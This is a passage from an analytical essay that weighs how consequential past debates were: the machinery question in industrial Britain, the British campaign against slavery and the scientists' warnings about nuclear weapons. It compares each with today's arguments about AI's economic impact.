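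The same difficulty affects comparisons with AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is arguably a method that leads to a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics, so it might achieve on its own what once took several inventions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, place AI a level lower, with electricity and the internet. They add that calling it normal does not mean its effects are small.

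### What people could see at the time

Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that the transformation was "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". An ordinary English person in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but, according to Wrigley, would have been astonished to hear that later generations would consider the one under way in England more important.

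Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the best economists of the time, did no better. All three rejected the idea that growth could raise most people's living standards indefinitely. They reasoned that production required labour, capital and land, and the supply of land was fixed. Wool needed pasture, and smelting iron needed woodland for charcoal. As the economy grew, farmers had to use poorer soil or work the good soil harder, so each extra worker and each extra pound of capital produced less. Profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. Ricardo thought this outcome would be permanent because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

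This was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence they had. Wrigley (2003) argues in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that Smith was right to see Britain as following the Netherlands, which had already grown rapidly. By 1700 about a third of the Dutch lived in towns of 5,000 people or more, a larger share than in England a century later. The Dutch economy then stagnated for a hundred years. Britain avoided this stagnation largely because it burned coal, which freed industry from depending on what the land could grow each year. Malthus's theory that population tends to outrun food was ceasing to be true in Britain when he published it in 1798.

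Growth was also too slow to notice. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later argued for much lower growth, and Wrigley derives a rise of only 29% from Crafts's figures. Output per head hardly grew between 1760 and 1780. Even from 1801 to 1831 it grew by only about half a percent a year, or 17% in total. A bad harvest or a war could easily hide such slow growth from people at the time.

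Some people did notice extraordinary changes in particular industries. The London magistrate Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the previous thirty years of progress in manufactures inspired wonder and astonishment. But he was describing cotton and steam engines, and nobody could yet know that growth would continue for two centuries. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that this limit applies to history in general, since an event's significance depends partly on what comes after it. The term "industrial revolution" also came late. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used it in 1837 and Friedrich Engels in 1845, but it became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884.

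### The machinery question

People in Britain therefore had no debate about whether to have an industrial revolution. They did argue fiercely about machines, in what historians call the machinery question. In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash the frames of employers who used them to make cheap goods and cut wages. They signed their letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The Luddite attacks soon spread to cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers. Parliament had already sided with the manufacturers in 1809, when it repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the woollen trade.

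Farm labourers had a similar grievance. During the Napoleonic Wars, when about a tenth of working-age men were away fighting, farmers bought threshing machines to separate grain from straw. When the soldiers came home, they found machines doing their work and their wages collapsed, according to the economic historian Bruno Caprettini, quoted in *Weekly Top Picks #113* (Romero, 2026). Caprettini and his colleagues calculate that the machines displaced at least a third of pre-war rural jobs. In 1830 labourers across southern England destroyed hundreds of the machines in the Captain Swing riots, which Caprettini calls the largest episode of social disorder in English history.

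Most economists told the workers that they were mistaken, because machines made goods cheaper and the displaced would soon find other jobs. Ricardo had agreed, but in 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had changed his mind. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

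He explained why with an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000 for the capitalist to spend. One year he has half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. After he has spent his usual £2,000, only £5,500 is left to pay for labour the following year.

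The capitalist still has £20,000 of capital, because the machine is part of it, and he can still make £2,000 a year. But the fund for wages has fallen from £13,000 to £5,500. At the old wage, more than half the workers lose their jobs. The capitalist is no worse off, so he has no reason to avoid using the machine, even though the country now produces fewer goods.

Ricardo did not think this was the usual result. He had assumed a sudden change to make the principle clear, but in practice owners introduced machines gradually and often paid for them out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more, and they could use those savings to employ people again. He opposed discouraging the use of machinery, because capital would then go abroad and British workers would be even worse off.

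### How much the argument changed

The machine-breakers did very little to slow industrialisation. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in connection with the Luddite attacks in 1813, when Britain had about 2,400 power looms. It had about 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833, according to Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton trade. The farm labourers had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the riots kept threshing machines off many farms for years, but this affected only one type of machine in one part of the country. Even if Parliament had banned power looms, manufacturers in Belgium and the United States would presumably have kept installing them, as Ricardo's warning about capital implies. The debate could therefore have done almost nothing to change whether the world industrialised.

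Debate may have had more effect on who gained from industrialisation. For a long time, owners of land and factories gained most, since, as Maw points out, average income grew much faster than wages. Campaigners for shorter hours won a series of Factory Acts. The early ones, of 1802 and 1819, achieved little because no paid inspectors enforced them. The Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and created four inspectors. This was more than sixty years after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered cotton mill. An Act of 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. Many men's hours fell as well, because mills could hardly run without the women and teenagers.

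It is unclear how much of the improvement these laws caused. In Gallardo Albarrán's index, working hours stopped rising around 1800, well before any effective Act. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour was declining anyway as families grew richer and new machines needed fewer small children. The Acts probably brought the change forward rather than causing all of it. They may have mattered more as an example than for their immediate effect, since other countries later adopted factory inspection and limits on hours.

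The machinery question could also have mattered indirectly, through its influence on Karl Marx. In *Capital*, Marx praised Ricardo for changing his mind, and he built a large part of his theory on the claim that capitalists use machines to weaken workers. By about 1980, roughly a third of humanity lived under governments that called themselves Marxist. If those governments owe even a little of their existence to the argument over machines, it was among the most consequential arguments of the nineteenth century. However, Marx drew on many other sources, and the revolutions in Russia and China depended heavily on war. The ranking again depends on whether a dispute about looms and a dispute about capitalism count as one debate.

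### The comparison with AI

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an open letter about AI and the economy. The signatories write that AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions that will steer it towards helping people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the accompanying release, names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints the whole letter and reports that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000 within days.

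The signatories say only that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" bring about the transformation, so someone who gives it a 10% chance could sign. That makes the long list of names weaker evidence than it looks. But the signatories also claim that people still have leverage over how AI develops and who benefits, which most comparisons with the Industrial Revolution leave out.

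Speed is central to their case. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. The British record suggests the problem could be worse than he implies, because Parliament had decades and used most of them badly. Technology executives who use the comparison tend to leave this out, and Wright (2026) notes in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* that they usually also omit the inequality, mechanised warfare and carbon emissions that came with industry.

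The economist John Cochrane draws the opposite lesson. Axios reports that he mocked the idea that policymakers should act before they know what they are doing, and was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. History gives him some support, since Malthus, Ricardo and Smith's followers would have prepared the government of 1800 for a century of stagnation. But the Factory Acts also steered industrialisation, and British growth was faster after 1850 than before. Parliament passed them in response to visible harms, so they are a good argument for regulation but a weaker one for acting in advance. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed the letter, replied that the industry currently aims to displace people from meaningful work, so waiting is also a choice.

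Brianna Rosen, who runs a programme on cyber technology policy at the University of Oxford, objects to the comparison. According to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she thinks AI's speed and scale make earlier revolutions poor guides to it, and that the analogy gives people a false sense of security. This is a good argument against anyone who expects workers to adjust because they did in the past. It is weaker against the letter, whose signatories use the comparison to cause alarm and stress the difference in speed themselves. Muehlhauser's measures also remain usable, since changes in life expectancy or income can be measured whether they take two centuries or two decades.

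A faster revolution would be much easier to recognise. Romero quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as saying he would love to compress 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into 20. On DeLong's figures, that would require world income per head to grow by about 19% a year, compared with an average of under 2% between 1800 and 2000. Growth that fast would be obvious in the national accounts within a year or two, whereas economists were still revising their estimates of British growth in the 1780s two centuries after that decade.

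## The campaign against slavery: how much an argument can change

The arguments about printing and machinery did little to stop either. But when Lanos calls the AI debate the most consequential argument humanity has ever had, the comparison also includes arguments that weren't about new technology, such as those about religion, government and rights. The British campaign against slavery is one of the strongest rivals of this kind. Slavery was ancient and profitable when a small group set out in 1787 to end part of it by persuading people. By 1838, nearly 800,000 people in the British colonies were free. If the campaign caused this, the debate had far more leverage (effect on the probability of the outcome) than the quarrel over power looms.

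The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky placed the campaign against slavery "among the three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations (quoted in Wyman-McCarthy 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). William MacAskill, in the 2022 book that Wyman-McCarthy reviews, counts it among the most important changes of values in history.

### From the first petitions to emancipation

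According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone tried to end it. British ships carried 52% of the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar.

The campaigners who founded the London abolition committee in 1787 first targeted the slave trade, expecting slavery to wither without new captives. In 1788 they and their allies sent Parliament 102 petitions with more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, the names of nearly a fifth of adult men. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France then made reform look dangerous, and bills failed repeatedly until 1805. Parliament banned the trade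 to captured French colonies in 1806 and the entire British trade in 1807.

Slavery persisted, so in 1823 the campaigners began campaigning against slavery itself. In May 1833 they delivered over 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. One petition, according to The New York Review of Books, was a roll nearly half a mile long with the names of 187,000 women. The Act that Parliament passed that year forced the people it freed to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years. It also paid the owners £20 million, between 5 and 6% of a year's national income on Kaufmann and Pape's figures, and gave the enslaved people nothing. After another round of petitions, apprenticeship ended in 1838.

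Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave traders. The Royal Navy patrolled off Africa, and by the usual estimate it freed about 150,000 people from captured ships. But it had no right to search most foreign vessels, and slavers changed flags. They carried about 2.25 million Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1860. The historian David Eltis, whose work The New York Review of Books discusses, estimates that the number would have been about 290,000 higher without British pressure, which means that pressure prevented roughly one crossing in nine. The Brazilian trade ended only after British warships attacked slavers in Brazilian harbours in 1850, and the Cuban trade lasted until 1867.

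### Did slavery end because it no longer paid?

The historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar islands had been in irreversible decline since American independence, with worn-out soil, indebted planters, and more sugar than the protected British market could absorb. British capitalists, he said, were turning towards free trade and had less use for the islands. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but thought that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation", and that it had also forced the end of the slave trade in 1807. If he was right, the debate did very little to bring about abolition.

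Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that Britain abandoned the slave trade when its slave economy was at the height of its potential. He used overseas trade statistics, as Williams had, to show that trade with the West Indies grew sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century. The region's share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, according to figures Kaufmann and Pape take from Drescher and the historian Roger Anstey. In the 35 years after Parliament abolished the trade, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

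This is strong evidence against Williams's account of 1807. It is less decisive for 1833, because by then 26 years without new captives had weakened slavery in some colonies, such as Barbados. The New York Review of Books also points out that Drescher did not explain why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. This gap matters because politicians acted on what they believed, without access to Drescher's figures.

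Williams's point about free trade has lasted better, as Wyman-McCarthy notes, because it led historians to look for links between antislavery and wider changes in society. But free trade and abolition sometimes conflicted directly. In 1841 abolitionists helped bring down a government that wanted to lower the duty on foreign sugar, much of it grown by enslaved people. When Parliament equalised the duties in 1846, demand for captives rose in Brazil and Cuba.

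Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. The eight items in their table add up to 1.95%, but the difference hardly affects the argument. Only 0.05% of national income went on ships, diplomacy and courts, and 0.09% on compensation for the planters. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, including 0.55% from the slave trade itself and 0.54% from exports to the West Indies. Those losses are counterfactual, and their size depends on how easily merchants could have put their ships and money to other uses.

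Even the smaller costs are evidence against the idea that abolition was merely convenient. In 1789, Sheffield cutlers sent a petition against the slave trade with 769 signatures, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Some members of Parliament later tried to end the naval patrols because of the expense. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the researchers Gwee and Tan studied the votes and found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols.

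That ideology involved more than concern for Africans. Kaufmann and Pape trace it to Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, who believed God would punish the nation for its sins. They also saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and the established Church, which discriminated against Dissenters at home. The argument against slavery therefore succeeded partly because it was also about religion and politics in England.

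### How easily it could have failed

If slavery was still profitable, economic decline did not force Parliament to act. The petitions may not have been enough to force it either. Kaufmann and Pape count only about thirty committed abolitionists in the Commons before 1807, and conclude that the campaign succeeded because it was lucky in forming coalitions. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so abolition no longer looked like a French revolutionary idea. The death of the prime minister, William Pitt, in 1806 then brought in a government determined to pass abolition. In 1833 the campaigners benefited from an economic depression and a crisis over who could vote, which ended with Dissenters making up about 21% of the electorate.

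Because abolition depended partly on luck of this kind, the debate should not get all the credit. The campaign gave the new government of 1806 a popular cause to take up, but under a different government the bill might have failed again, as it had for over a decade.

In his book *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, points to an earlier accident. During the American Revolution, British and American politicians blamed each other for slavery, and a practice that many people privately disliked became a political issue. Brown told the magazine Asterisk that the Revolution made the antislavery movement possible but did not cause it. People had disapproved of slavery for centuries without acting, so he thinks they could have continued that way. MacAskill relies heavily on this work when he argues that abolition was not inevitable.

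Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was "actually very unlikely", and that he knew of no slaveholding society in the Americas that had given up slavery because it no longer paid. He thinks slavery could have continued into the early twentieth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with Asterisk, he goes further and says it could have lasted well into that century, since no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. But he also says of the counterfactual, "There's no way to know", and declines to call today's worldwide consensus against slavery unlikely or highly contingent.

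Critics usually object that industrial economies would have had little use for forced labour. Brown answers that slaveholders throughout history have also used people as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex, so slavery could have continued without plantations. In Cuba, enslaved workers ran mechanised sugar mills. But the first mass movement against slavery arose in the first country to industrialise, and Brown accepts that historians have not settled how the movement and industrialisation were connected.

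His claim about British example and force seems too strong. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the French emancipation of 1848 to that year's revolution and say British pressure had little to do with it. They also think foreign help made little difference in the United States, where only a war could defeat the slaveholders.

Haiti is the clearest exception. In 1791 enslaved people revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas, where they numbered around half a million. They won their freedom, defeated the army Napoleon sent to retake the colony, and founded an independent state in 1804, three years before Parliament banned even the slave trade. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral change with ending slavery while neglecting revolution, war and the payments to slaveowners, and for mentioning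 Haiti mainly in his endnotes. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, calls his understanding of history strangely naive.

MacAskill includes "enslaved rebels" among the people who ended slavery, so the disagreement is about emphasis. It still affects the estimate of leverage, because if revolts would have ended slavery in Jamaica by 1850, the petitions freed people there only a few years sooner. Haiti shows that a revolt could succeed. Brown thinks Haiti was exceptional, because planters everywhere used mutilation and terror to prevent revolts, and no earlier revolt had overthrown slavery in an entire colony.

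A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped to change the debate in Britain. After the revolt, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. The news disgusted the British public and strengthened the campaign for emancipation. It is therefore hard to say how much credit for the result belongs to the rebels and how much to the campaigners in Britain.

### Years of slavery avoided

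One measure of the debate's leverage is how much the campaign raised the probability of freedom throughout the British colonies by 1838. Someone who largely agrees with Williams might put that probability at 90% with the campaign and 80% without it, a leverage of 10 percentage points. Someone persuaded by Brown might say 55% with the campaign, given how much luck it needed, and 5% without it, a leverage of 50 points.

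The next step is to estimate how long slavery would have lasted if Parliament had not ended it. France is the nearest thing to a control case, because it had sugar colonies and philosophers who condemned slavery, but its abolitionists never built a mass movement. France abolished slavery during its first revolution, restored it in 1802 and ended it for good in 1848. If the British colonies had also waited until 1848, 800,000 people would have spent ten more years in slavery, or 8 million years in total.

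For the high estimate, suppose that slavery had lasted until 1920. The British colonies would have had 82 more years of it, or about 66 million person-years. If Brown is right about Britain's influence, other countries would have kept slavery too. The United States had almost four million enslaved people when the Civil War began, and 55 more years would add about 220 million person-years. Brazil and Cuba, which had roughly 1.9 million enslaved people around 1870 and abolished slavery in the 1880s, would add about 60 million.

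| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 10 points | 50 points |
| Slavery would otherwise have ended in | 1848 | 1920 |
| Places affected | British colonies | British colonies, United States, Brazil, Cuba |
| Years of slavery avoided if the debate was decisive | 8 million | about 350 million |
| The same, multiplied by leverage | 0.8 million | about 175 million |

The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the number of enslaved people would have stayed constant. In the British colonies it had been falling since 1807, because more people died than were born. The calculation also omits the Africans whom traders never shipped. If Eltis's 290,000 would each have lived ten years in slavery, including them would add about 3 million years before multiplying by leverage, which would greatly increase the low estimate but barely change the high one.

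The high estimate is more than two hundred times the low one. Leverage accounts for a factor of only five, and the rest comes from different assumptions about when and where slavery would otherwise have ended. Historians broadly agree about the petitions, the votes and the number of people freed, but those facts barely narrow the range of estimates for the debate's effect.

The American figure is the most doubtful part of the high estimate. Without it, the total after multiplying by leverage falls to about 63 million years, still nearly eighty times the low estimate. The American figure is easier to defend if the British and American arguments count as a single debate, since the southern states seceded after a party opposed to the spread of slavery won the presidency. But anyone who counts them that way must also attribute to the debate some share of a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

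By MacAskill's argument, slavery might have lasted beyond 1920 without the campaign, and might never have ended. In that case, the number of years of slavery avoided is still growing. Slavery is now illegal in every country. The treaties against the slave trade helped make the change last, and *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes them as one of the first international treaty regimes.

A full estimate would also have to subtract any years of forced labour that would not have happened without abolition. After emancipation, planters in Trinidad and Guiana brought in hundreds of thousands of Indian labourers under indentures, contracts that bound them to an employer for years. European governments later used the suppression of slavery to justify colonising Africa, where, as Brown points out, some forms of forced labour were almost indistinguishable from slavery.

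## Nuclear weapons: a debate its participants called decisive

Unlike the campaigners against slavery, who wanted to end a harm that was already happening, the scientists who argued over the atomic bomb wanted to prevent a future one. They described it in terms as strong as any now used about AI. Their debate is hard to judge because there has been no nuclear war in the roughly eighty years since. The warnings may have been exaggerated, or people may have heeded them or been lucky.

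### Ten years of warnings

In June 1945, a month before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, wrote a secret report on how the weapon would affect world politics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The scientists thought an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. To officials who considered such an agreement hopeless, they argued that the United States should delay revealing the bomb to extend its lead, because the arms race would begin the morning after other countries learned that the bomb worked. They called nuclear power "fraught with infinitely greater dangers than were all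 the inventions of the past", a comparison as broad as any in the AI debate.

The report had little chance of success. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). The committee's scientific panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, head of the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

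The debate then became public. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, published in March 1946 and usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) urged the government to develop a workable plan for international control before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped". They thought inspectors could not police national industries that produced bomb-grade material, so they wanted a new UN agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its territory.

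President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the agency but left more of the mining to private companies. He also insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called life itself "the most important subject that can engage mankind" and told the delegates to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". Such language was already common enough to be tiresome. A week later The Spectator (1946) said there had been room for just one more great speech about the atom, and asked for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts.

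The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, leaving the veto intact. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

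The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials had to decide whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because its existence would be an intolerable "threat to the future of the human race". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The committee still supported atomic weapons. Its report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, and both groups argued that the existing stockpile was enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

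The Atomic Energy Commission, which had asked for the advice, wrote that it could not finally resolve the question on its own, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman resolved it on 31 January 1950, when he directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). Officials had argued mostly in secret, so the public learned of the debate mainly through his decision.

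McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces the last of the famous warnings to "Man's Peril", a talk that the philosopher Bertrand Russell broadcast on the BBC in December 1954. Russell turned the talk into a manifesto, which Albert Einstein signed days before he died. Its eleven signatories asked scientists to meet and assess the danger, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. In the text, reprinted in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), they speak as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". No government changed its policy in response, but scientists from both sides of the Cold War have met since 1957, first in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

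### What the arguments changed

The critics lost every decision they tried to influence directly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that Stalin considered vital to Soviet security. The Baruch Plan would have started with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep its bombs until much later. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

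Neither government much wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought the Soviet Union would need many years to catch up and saw no reason to surrender their advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. One historian thinks that might have happened if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the debate over control could hardly have changed the outcome, however well people argued. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have led to a different outcome.

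The argument over the hydrogen bomb is harder to assess. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the weapon, had told Fermi in 1945 that if it was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet version, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But the physicist Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, came to think the committee's advice was basically correct, as he wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. These views are compatible, because the United States might have been safe without an early hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union had built one anyway.

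Later critics had more success. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing spread to many countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in 1958, resumed them in 1961–62, and agreed in 1963 to test only underground. The treaty is hard to explain without public alarm about fallout, since the generals on both sides would have preferred to keep testing freely. But the treaty did much more for public health than for disarmament. Testing continued underground, where about three quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place. A 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force.

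Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty's supporters give it much of the credit, but most countries never tried to build a bomb, and several that did, including Taiwan and South Korea, stopped under American pressure. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from their allies as well as their enemies. They might have achieved much the same without the treaty, through threats and security guarantees, though a treaty made it easier for a government to give up the bomb because it knew its neighbours were doing so too.

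Argument may have mattered most in creating a norm against using the bomb at all. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the best-known case for this. The United States fought North Korea, China and North Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although none of them could have retaliated in kind at the time. Moral revulsion explains this restraint more easily than deterrence does, and Tannenwald finds signs of that revulsion in officials' own discussions. Practical concerns could also explain the restraint in Korea, since in 1950 the American stockpile was small, there were few suitable targets, and the Soviet Union might have responded on its ally's behalf. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if it was much more effective than a conventional one. The public's aversion therefore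 seems weaker than Tannenwald's theory suggests, although the norm may be stronger among the officials who make the decision.

Deterrence is a much better explanation for the peace between the two superpowers. Once each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither could gain by striking first, and leaders could understand this without reading Russell. The political scientist John Mueller argues that even the bomb was unnecessary, because the memory of the Second World War was enough to keep the great powers from fighting again. On either account, the scientists' warnings contributed little to peace. Their defenders can reply that deterrence works only if leaders understand how terrible the weapons are, and that scientists helped to teach them, though leaders probably learned more from photographs of Hiroshima and from the tests themselves.

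### Scoring a warning when nothing has happened

The warnings contained several kinds of prediction, and some of them had dates, so it is possible to check them.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, 1945: other nations could overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb after four |
| Franck and colleagues: it is doubtful that the first bombs will break Japan's will to resist | Japan announced its surrender six days after Nagasaki, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed |
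| General Advisory Committee, 1949: a better than even chance of a hydrogen bomb within five years | The United States tested one after three |
| General Advisory Committee, majority: "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union will have one within a decade | It tested a full-scale one after six years, and a smaller bomb that used some fusion after four |
| Franck and colleagues: without international control, an arms race is certain and will probably lead to war | The arms race followed, but no nuclear war has |

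The scientists were good at forecasting technology. Franck and his colleagues predicted the Soviet bomb far better than American intelligence and military planners, who were taken by surprise, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. They were less reliable about strategy. They thought an American threat to retaliate would offer little protection, because bombers would have to carry the bombs a long way. They also thought the only real alternative to international control was to disperse the country's cities and industries. They did not foresee missiles in submarines, which an enemy could not destroy in a surprise attack. Their success with forecasts that gave dates is therefore only weak support for their prediction of war.

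A vague warning can also be partly right and partly wrong. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) concludes that Baruch's "fearful prophecy proved all too accurate", and cites his statement that failure would make every man the slave of fear. That is a fair assessment of the statement. But Baruch also said the world must choose between peace and destruction, and it instead got an arms race and many smaller wars. Counting only the accurate parts of such speeches would make nearly every prediction look right.

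If people act on a warning and prevent the catastrophe, the warning can look false because it worked. But anyone whose prediction failed can also claim this, so the claim needs evidence that people did something they would not otherwise have done. That evidence is reasonably good for the test ban and poor for the Baruch Plan. Even if a warning changed nothing and the event never occurred, it can have been reasonable to say that the event was probable, or only possible. A useful question is how much more probable eighty years without nuclear war would be if the danger had been small than if it had been large.

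### Eighty years without nuclear war

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, p, and each year is independent of the others. The probability of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is then (1 − p)⁸⁰.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Probability of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war is about 45% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 92% if it is 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67%. This is weaker evidence than the dark clouds in the earlier example, which favoured rain by four to one. For the record to favour 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one, the world would have to go about 330 years without a nuclear war.

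The record is much stronger evidence against very high estimates. The record is more than 4,000 times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with one of 10%. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The arms race continued, and he was wrong. Franck and his colleagues said only that war was likely, and gave no date. If they meant an even chance over 80 years, that implies a yearly risk of about 0.9%, and the record is only weak evidence against that.

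If the annual risk of nuclear war stayed at 1%, the chance of avoiding one for another 300 years would be about 5%. Anyone who expects to avoid nuclear war for centuries must therefore think that the present danger is temporary or that the risk is already much lower than 1%.

The assumption of a constant risk is false, since the danger was greater in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s. This matters less for the past than for predictions. The probability of having survived depends almost entirely on the total of the yearly risks, so a few dangerous years can be averaged with many safe ones, but the Cold War average may be a poor guide to the next decade. It is also doubtful that the yearly risks are independent, because one crisis can make the next more likely, or can frighten governments into preventing it, as when the Cuban missile crisis led to a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

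A selection effect also makes the years of peace weaker evidence about the risk of a nuclear war that causes extinction. Nobody would survive such a war, so anyone looking back will find that none has happened, however great the danger was. The record is still useful for judging the risk of most plausible nuclear wars, which would leave many survivors.

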